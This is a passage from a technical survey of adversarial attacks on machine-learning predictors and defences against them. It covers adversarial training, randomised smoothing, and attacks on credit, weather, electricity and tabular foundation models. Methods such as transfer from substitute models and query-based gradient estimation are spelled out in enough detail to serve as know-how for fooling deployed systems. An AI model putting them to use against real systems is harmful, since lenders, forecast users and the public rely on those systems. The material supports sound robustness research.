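| CIFAR-100 | Extra images, same network | 60.86 → 69.15 | 30.03 → 36.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | Larger network, same generated images | 87.35 → 88.74 | 58.50 → 66.10 |
| ImageNet | Larger network | 72.72 → 77.00 | 49.46 → 57.70 |

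Ordinary networks also improve with more data and greater size, so the ImageNet row alone does not show that the gap is narrowing. On CIFAR-10 the gap has clearly narrowed, since ordinary networks of this type were already near 95%. Under the L2 budget of 0.5, the gap can disappear. One network trained with generated images scores 95.16% without an attack and 83.68% under attack, while RobustBench's ordinary network with the same architecture scores 94.78% without an attack.

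A shortage of data and capacity therefore caused much of the early loss on CIFAR-10. The share of the remaining loss that is inherent is unknown and depends on the attacker's budget, because a large enough budget lets the attacker turn an image of one class into an image of another.

### Training against a shared budget

The training methods above give each input its own perturbation budget. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) train against an attacker who can divide one budget across the whole dataset, as in the 2-Wasserstein ball. They modify TRADES by replacing its inner search with the shared-budget attack that stops changing an image once it is misclassified.

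A shared budget is awkward for training in batches, because how much of it the attacker should use on one batch depends on all the others. Bai and colleagues estimate the typical size of the loss gradient from a random tenth of the training data. A batch whose gradients are twice the typical size then gets twice the usual budget.

They applied this as extra training, for at most 20 passes through the original CIFAR-10 images, to five networks that were already robust. The budget was 8/255, and the table shows accuracy before and after:

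| Data behind the original network | No attack | Separate budgets | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2019) | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
| CIFAR-10 only (2024) | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| Extra photographs | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| 20 million generated images, first network | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
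| 20 million generated images, second network | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

All five networks improved against the shared budget, but the three that had been trained on more data got worse against separate budgets. Bai and colleagues blame the decline on the return to a small dataset, which seems plausible.

The separate-budget figures come from 20 steps of PGD and are about three to four points higher than RobustBench's for the original networks, so gains of two or three points are weak evidence of improvement. The gains of up to ten points against the shared budget are more convincing. The experiment has no comparison group with the same extra training under separate budgets, so it cannot show how much of the improvement comes from sharing the budget.

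### The attack as a random channel

Adversarial training prepares a predictor for one attack on each input, but a defender rarely knows what the attacker will do. Arce and colleagues instead derive two defences from their distribution over attacks, p(x′ | x, θ), which they call a channel.

The first leaves training alone and, like the grain buyer who allows for false labels, averages the forecasts for the possible originals at prediction time:

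p(y | x′) ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ p(y | xᵢ, θ), with wᵢ proportional to p(x′ | xᵢ, θ).

The xᵢ are stored training inputs, and the defender repeats the calculation for several parameter sets from the posterior. An "online" version gives more weight to parameter sets that make x′ more probable. This defence assumes that the outcome depends on the original input and that the attack doesn't change the outcome, which is true of misreporting.

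Suppose the original inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the channel adds normal noise with variance 1, and the predictor is 2x. If the defender sees 1, the original input has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5. The forecast's mean is therefore 1 instead of 2, and uncertainty about the original input adds 2 to its variance.

The second defence trains through the channel. It draws altered versions of each training input and favours parameters that make the recorded outcome probable at those versions:

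E[p(yᵢ | x′, θ)], where x′ follows p(x′ | xᵢ, θ).

At prediction time the model uses x′ unchanged, so a forecast takes no extra time. The model assumes that the altered input generates the outcome. This assumption is false for a winery's invented measurements, but it pushes the model to give similar forecasts throughout the region an attack can reach. The method reduces to ordinary adversarial training if the channel always returns the worst-case input and we replace the posterior with the single best parameter set under a flat prior.

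Arce and colleagues tested both defences on handwritten digits with an L2 budget of 2. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Defence | No attack | One step | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 32 | 6 | 53 |
| Training on one-step attacks | 87 | 44 | 14 | 60 |
| Training on one-step attacks with added noise | 96 | 81 | 67 | 84 |
| Training on a mixture of attacks | 97 | 86 | 70 | 87 |
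| Training on attacks from a second network | 96 | 81 | 60 | 83 |
| Inferring the original, online | 89 | 83 | 81 | 84 |

The second row uses one-step training, which was already known to fail against PGD. Arce and colleagues present it as standard adversarial training and conclude that the random channel does much better, but the method of Mądry and colleagues trains on many-step attacks. Random noise is also a known remedy for the failure of one-step training, as the timings above illustrate. The jump from 14% to 67% may therefore reflect the weakness of one-step training more than the benefit of Bayesian modelling.

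The last row has the best result under PGD, but every attack in the test followed gradients. A gradient-free attack would show whether averaging over stored inputs removes bad inputs or only hides them from gradient search. This defence is also slow. Predicting one digit took 2,470 milliseconds instead of 1.6, even with only 100 stored images and five parameter sets. Predictions for the regressions, which have few covariates, took about five times as long as usual.

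On the wine data, PGD raised the undefended model's root-mean-square error from 0.75 to 15.19, but after training on the mixture, the error rose only from 0.74 to 1.09. On California house prices, training on the mixture was worse than no defence. PGD raised the error from 0.23 to 0.52 with that training and from 0.20 to 0.43 without it. Training on attacks from a second network gave a slightly lower error under PGD than no defence, 0.41, but a higher error without an attack, 0.33.

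### Sampling attacks instead of optimising them

The attack-based channels in these tests still start with optimisation, since they take a gradient step and then add noise. An earlier method from 2018, Bayesian Adversarial Learning, has an attacker who samples. As Arce and colleagues describe it, the attacker draws an altered dataset D′ with probability proportional to

exp(L(D′, θ) − αc(D′)),

where c is the cost of the alteration and α its weight. If two alterations cost the same and have losses of 2 and 1, the attacker picks the worse one 73% of the time, whereas an exact optimiser always picks it. Training therefore covers a wider range of bad inputs. The learner then draws parameters with probability proportional to the prior times exp(−L(D′, θ)), and the two take turns.

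Taking turns like this is a standard way to sample from a joint distribution, but Arce and colleagues prove that no joint distribution fits both rules. The learner's rule requires a factor of exp(−L), and the attacker's requires a factor of exp(L). Only a term that depends on both the data and the parameters could reconcile them, and the learner's rule does not allow one. The resulting parameters are therefore not draws from any valid posterior. The method might still work as a defence, which the proof does not address.

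### Guarantees without a search

Every robust accuracy above depends on how good the search for worst-case inputs was. Exact verification removes this dependence for small networks. Randomised smoothing, a method that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, also works for large networks because it needs only their outputs.

The defender adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every covariate, classifies many noisy copies of the input, and returns the most common class. Suppose the base classifier gives this class with probability p, which is above one half. An attacker who shifts the input by an L2 distance r changes the noisy copies only slightly, because the two clouds of noise overlap. Among all classifiers with the same p, the easiest to attack is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For that classifier, p falls to

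Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so no attack within that radius can change the smoothed answer.

| Share of noisy copies in the top class | Certified L2 radius, σ = 0.25 | Certified L2 radius, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 95% | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| 99% | 0.58 | 1.16 |

The guarantee covers the smoothed answer, not the underlying network. A guaranteed answer can still be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only inputs whose answer is both correct and certified at the stated radius.

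Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates a lower limit by sampling. If 1,000 copies all agree, p is above 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius can be at most 2.46σ. With 100,000 copies it can reach 3.81σ, but each prediction then takes 100,000 runs of the network. More noise also extends the radius, but it hides details the classifier needs.

Arce and colleagues show that smoothing is a special case of their first defence, with normal noise as the channel, every original equally likely beforehand and a single parameter set. The certificate holds without those assumptions, even against an attacker who picks the worst change within the radius and adds no noise.

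Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, apart from the small sampling error, while RobustBench's figures, such as the 84.97% for CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 0.5, are upper bounds. To certify an image at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, the base classifier has to label at least 97.7% of the noisy copies correctly. If it labels 90% correctly, the certified radius is only 0.32, even if no attack of size 0.5 would succeed, because the proof must hold for every classifier with that score, including the most fragile one.

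The difference is larger under L∞. Changing all 3,072 values of a small photograph by 8/255, the usual L∞ budget, produces a change with an L2 length of 1.74. Certifying that budget this way with σ = 0.5 requires the predictor to label 99.97% of very noisy copies correctly. A certificate at an L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees protection only up to an L∞ budget of about 2.3/255.

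## How exposed are predictors used in practice?

Most of the figures so far come from models that researchers attacked on their own computers. Such tests can show that damaging inputs exist and that a search can find them, but not whether an outsider could get those inputs into a working system or would gain from doing so. Tests on deployed systems help show whether an outsider could get them in, because the attack also has to get past safeguards such as query limits, other checks and human reviewers. Only records of real attacks show what people do for gain, and these are incomplete because a fraudster whose false loan application succeeded has no reason to publish it and the lender may never notice.

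Some companies publish their models' weights, so researchers can attack the same models that others build products on. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used PGD to attack two open models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama was less accurate before the attack but lost less accuracy under it, so a model's ordinary test score is a poor guide to its exposure.

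### A credit model

*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (December 2025) reports a white-box attack on a small neural network that predicts loan defaults. The study does not name its dataset. The attacker could change each standardised covariate by up to 0.05, or $1,500 for an income with a standard deviation of $30,000. The search took ten signed-gradient steps of 0.01. A projection kept each covariate within its valid range and left fixed categories unchanged, but did not enforce rules that link several covariates.

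The main measure was the AUROC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random defaulter than to a random borrower who repays. PGD lowered the AUROC from 0.735 to 0.658 and accuracy from 81.3% to 74.3%. With a budget of 0.01 the AUROC was about 0.71, and with 0.10 it was about 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The study also reports that the portfolio's expected loss rose by 5%, from 15,071 to 15,841 in notional units. Each loan's expected loss is

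predicted probability of default × share lost on default × amount owed.

The attack changes only the first factor, so the 5% is a change in the lender's estimated losses, not its actual losses. The attacker also maximises error, which means making good borrowers look risky as well as making bad borrowers look safe. Real applicants who lie do so to look safer, which would lower the lender's estimate while its actual losses grew.

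Adversarial training raised the AUROC by about 0.008 in both cases, to 0.743 without an attack and 0.666 under PGD, so the attack still lowered it by about as much as it had for the ordinary network. Calibration, the match between predicted and actual default rates, improved more clearly. The average calibration error under attack fell from 0.081 to about 0.03.

### Weather and electricity forecasts

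*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) attacks GenCast, a Google model with public weights. GenCast starts from random noise and refines it in 40 steps into a forecast for the next 12 hours, then repeats the process for later times. Computing a gradient through all these steps takes too much computation, so the attack replaces the 40 steps with two, one at a high noise level and one at a low level. It draws new noise in each of its 50 search steps so that the altered input does not depend on one particular draw.

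The researchers wanted to represent an attacker who controls one of about a hundred weather satellites. They let the attack increase the noise in each variable by at most 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, the usual gap between a short-range forecast and the final estimate of the weather. They then tried to produce false extremes two days ahead in 100 populated places:

| Forecast | Average change at the full budget | Noise increase needed for an extreme forecast | Detection rate |
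|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 30.7 m/s | about 0.08% | 3.1% |
| Temperature | 24.6 °C | about 0.08% | 3.0% |
| Rain in 12 hours | 221 mm | under 0.05% | 0.2% |

An extreme here is a deviation from the seasonal norm beyond the 99th percentile. The last column gives the chance that a statistical test would detect the smallest sufficient attack, even if the defender knew the natural noise level exactly. The attack also moved the predicted landfall of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans.

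The abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the experiments limit the size of the changes, not their number. They also alter the finished grid of weather values, whereas a real attacker would have to alter satellite readings, which weather centres combine with many other sources to produce the grid. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the attacker would have to keep up the deception because forecasts are updated continually. The results establish that GenCast is very sensitive to its inputs, but it is still unknown whether one satellite operator could exploit this.

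Claims about tiny changes also need checking because a change that is small in total can be large at each altered value. In *Forecasting Fails*, an attack on the weather model FourCastNet altered only surface temperatures around South America. Its total size was 10.5% of the size of random noise that FourCastNet is known to withstand. But the noise covered 20 variables across the globe, while the attack covered one variable at 60,000 grid points. Based on these figures, the typical change per altered value was about 0.59, roughly twice the noise's 0.3. Even so, the regional forecast did not fully match the attacker's target.

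Energy forecasts are similarly vulnerable because they rely on weather data from external sources. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) describes two attacks on an electricity price model. Both made their largest changes to the day-ahead forecasts of solar and onshore wind power. The attack that maximised error shifted the whole price profile up or down, and did more damage than the one that aimed for a particular profile. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) describes attacks on electricity demand forecasts through their weather inputs, which it describes as easier to tamper with than the other inputs.

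### Tabular foundation models

Most models for tabular data learn from one dataset. A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN or TabICL, learns beforehand from a huge number of artificial tables. The user then gives it some labelled rows, called the context, and a row to classify. The model predicts that row's label without further training.

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested both with the Constrained Adaptive Attack, the combination of gradient and evolutionary search described earlier, and a distance budget of 0.5. The table shows the percentage of positive cases, such as phishing addresses, that each model classified correctly before and after the attack:

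| Model | Loans | Phishing addresses | Intensive-care patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| STG (neural network) | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

The foundation models are about as exposed as XGBoost, a standard choice in industry, and much more exposed than STG. Their true accuracy under attack on phishing addresses is probably lower than the main test's result. That test ran the evolutionary search for 100 rounds, and accuracy more than halved when the search ran for 200 rounds instead of 50. Doubling the distance budget made almost no difference on loans or phishing addresses.

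A new way to defend these models is to change their context without changing their weights. When Djilani and colleagues replaced rows of the context with attacked versions that kept their correct labels, accuracy on attacked loans rose from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. An adversarially trained STG reached 81.5%.

### Attacking through a substitute

An attacker who can't see a model can attack a substitute instead, as in the winery tests. For two linear predictors, it is easy to work out how much of the attack carries over to the real model. Let βₛ be the substitute's coefficients, βᵥ the victim's, and θ the angle between them. The attacker uses an L2 budget of ε in the direction of βₛ, which shifts the victim's prediction by

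ε × (βₛ·βᵥ)/‖βₛ‖₂ = ε‖βᵥ‖₂ cos θ.

An attacker with full knowledge achieves an effect of ε‖βᵥ‖₂. If the cosine is 0.5, an attacker using the substitute achieves half that effect and would need twice the budget to match it.

The same reasoning holds approximately for nonlinear models, as long as their input gradients point in similar directions near the attacked input. This is more likely if both models use the same covariates and learn from similar data. The attacker can improve the match by training the substitute on the victim's predictions. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* did this with TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost models that detected malicious network traffic. The substitute, a small neural network trained to reproduce each victim's predicted probabilities, gave the same label as the victim on 98–99% of unaltered rows.

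Even random changes to an input can change a prediction, so the study also tested random noise within the same L∞ budget. On one of its two datasets, with a budget of 0.5 standard deviations, the attack changed 64.7% of XGBoost's correct predictions and noise changed 26.1%. For TabPFN-2.5, the attack exceeded noise by at most 54 percentage points, at a budget of 0.3. These attacks could alter every covariate, and the study did not check whether the altered inputs were possible network traffic.

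Transfer between models is hard to predict. Djilani and colleagues found that inputs made for a network called VIME lowered TabPFNv2's accuracy on loans to 9.9%, almost as low as a direct attack did, but left it at 90.0% on phishing addresses. Inputs made for STG, the most robust network, transferred poorly to TabPFNv2 on both datasets.

Searching for bad inputs on a substitute network sometimes works better than searching on the predictor itself. On phishing addresses, TabICL's accuracy was 82.9% under a direct gradient search and 20.3% after the evolutionary search was added, but 17.5% on inputs made for another network, RLN. The direct search had evidently missed bad inputs, which is one sign of a weak attack.

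### How far past the boundary?

The smallest change that fools a substitute puts the input on the substitute's decision boundary. The victim's boundary is slightly different, so the attack may fail. In *Adversarial Perturbation Intensity Achieving Chosen Intra-Technique Transferability Level for Logistic Regression*, Gubri (2018) worked out how much further an attacker should move the input to reach a chosen probability of success.

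Logistic regression predicts the positive class if a linear score is above zero. With a large training sample, the estimated coefficients are approximately normally distributed around the true ones. Gubri uses the substitute's coefficients βₛ as the mean of the victim's and the substitute's estimated covariance matrix V as their covariance. The victim's score at x′ is then approximately normal with mean βₛ·x′ and variance x′ᵀVx′. The attacker who wants a negative label with probability a needs

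βₛ·x′ = −Φ⁻¹(a) √(x′ᵀVx′),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a = 50% the right side is zero, so an input on the substitute's boundary is a coin toss.

Take a substitute with the coefficients of the running example, −1 and 2, and no constant term. The input (0.5, 1) has a score of 1.5. The shortest route to the boundary is the change (0.3, −0.6), which leads to (0.8, 0.4), where the score is zero. If the attacker continues in the same direction, the formula gives these L2 lengths for the whole change:

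| Chance of fooling the victim | Standard error of each coefficient 0.2 | Standard error 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 95% | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| 99% | 0.86 | 1.22 |

With a standard error of 1, no change in this direction, however large, would reach 99%, because the attacker can't be sure the direction is right for the victim.

The formula somewhat overstates the attacker's success rate, because the substitute's coefficients are only estimates. If the attacker and the victim train on separate samples of equal size, the variance of the difference between their coefficients is 2V, so a nominal success rate of 95% is really about 88%.

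The attacker also needs to know how the victim fits its model. Gubri calculated how far an attacker would have to move one message from a real spam dataset to have a 95% chance of success. The answer was 1.33 times the distance to the substitute's boundary under one fitting method and 12.06 times under another, though the two methods gave almost equally accurate filters.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

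If a system returns a numerical score, an attacker can measure the score's slope by querying nearby inputs. In the running example, the prediction at (0.5, 0) is −0.5. Raising x₁ by 0.1 gives −0.6 and lowering it by 0.1 gives −0.4, so the slope is (−0.6 + 0.4)/0.2 = −1. This takes two queries per covariate. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 values, one gradient takes 6,144 queries, and a search of 50 steps takes 307,200. Measuring the slope in a few random directions instead takes fewer queries but gives a noisier estimate.

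The method fails on decision trees because their predictions stay constant until a covariate crosses a threshold, so most small changes appear to have no effect. It also fails when queries are scarce. Imgrund and colleagues point out that a weather service issuing a forecast every 12 hours would take about 500 days to answer 1,000 queries. Cloud services are easier targets because customers can send them as many inputs as they will pay for.

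### Testing a black box with shifted data

A tester without access to a model's gradients can still shift a whole dataset and observe how the predictions change. In *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, Monteiro and Loubes (2026) choose a new average for a covariate, such as age, and look for the dataset that has this average while staying as close as possible to the original in 2-Wasserstein distance.

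Let m be the old average age, t the new one, and sᵢ the change to person i's age. The squared distance is the average of sᵢ², and the average of sᵢ must be t − m. An average of squares is smallest when all the numbers are equal, so we get the closest dataset by adding t − m to everyone's age and changing nothing else. For images with a required average brightness, we add the same amount to every pixel.

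They moved each covariate's average as far as its 5th and 95th percentiles. In census data used to predict high incomes, shifting age or years of education changed nearly 10% of the predictions. Brightening pictures of clothing changed almost 20% of a network's labels, while darkening them had little effect.

The method's calculation does not use the model, so it cannot be a worst-case search, although the paper presents it as finding the worst or most influential distribution within a Wasserstein ball. It tests the effect of applying the same shift to all inputs, like the recalibrated sensor in the earlier comparison. The shifted cases also have no true labels, so a changed prediction is not necessarily an error, since a model of income, for example, should respond to age.

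The shifted data are also less realistic than the paper suggests. Adding 20 years to everyone's age turns a 90-year-old into a 110-year-old, and a 17-year-old into a 37-year-old who still has a teenager's job. But the test takes little compute, needs only the model's predictions, and can reveal a covariate that affects the model far more than its owner expected.

### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues (2022) worked with industry and could not identify a single attacker who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), which summarises their paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. In one of their cases, criminals had used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo, on phishing pages that had given a commercial detector trouble.

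Other known evasions are just as simple. Spammers put their text into images when filters could read only text. In 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber got malware past a Cylance antivirus product by appending strings from a video game. This was a test by researchers on a deployed product, as are many supposedly real attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases drawn mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Academics without malicious intent carried out some of these attacks, and it was unclear who else would want to.

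Little seems to have changed since. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the lack of concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to get past an intrusion detector. It argues that outsiders can't see such a detector's gradients and usually can't query it, and that blind changes are much easier to make. This is good evidence about common attacks but weaker evidence about rare, well-funded ones, because an altered input doesn't show how its author found it.

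A worst-case test measures a weakness that people can also find without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a search that uses gradients to choose which positions in a file to change, then tries many candidate changes. It suggests that an attacker without gradients could follow much the same procedure with random choices. If a predictor's exact worst-case loss over a feasible set is low, nobody confined to that set can cause a high loss, with or without gradients.

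This is a sound reason to run the test, but the test has limits. A failed search does not rule out a cleverer or luckier attack, and a criminal who blurs a logo produces an image far outside the small norm balls that most tests search. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) similarly says that it is unclear how the standard test applies to deployed systems and that attackers have other methods. Most companies should first test the simple tricks that criminals already use. Worst-case search matters more where one error is very damaging or the weights are public.

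### What a tester should report

For a loan model, a useful report might contain these entries:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Feasible set and units | Stated income can rise by up to $1,500; credit-bureau fields are fixed; the instalment is recomputed |
| Outcome | The original repayment outcome, because applicants misreport their income without changing it |
| Attacker's knowledge | Predicted probabilities for 2,000 queries, but no weights or training data |
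| Search | 50 PGD steps on a substitute, with the loss, step size and five random starts stated |
| Results | Accuracy at limits of $0, $500, $1,500 and $3,000, next to random noise of the same size |

By this standard, the credit study does well on the attacker's knowledge and the search settings, and it tries several budgets. But it gives them only in standard deviations of an unnamed dataset, so readers can't tell how many dollars of false income the attacker could add.

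*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* is a better model for reporting results. It ran every test five times with different samples, checked that the victim gave the same answer twice for an unaltered row, and measured how well the substitute matched the victim. It also compared the attack with noise at five budgets. These are TabICL's results at the smallest and largest, as the attack's lead over noise in percentage points:

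| Budget in standard deviations | CIC-IDS2017 (network traffic) | N-BaIoT (traffic from connected devices) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 35.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.50 | 0.6 | 51.4 |

Testing only one budget can make the search look useless. This happens on N-BaIoT at the smallest budget and on CIC-IDS2017 at the largest, where random noise of that size fools the model almost as often as the attack does.
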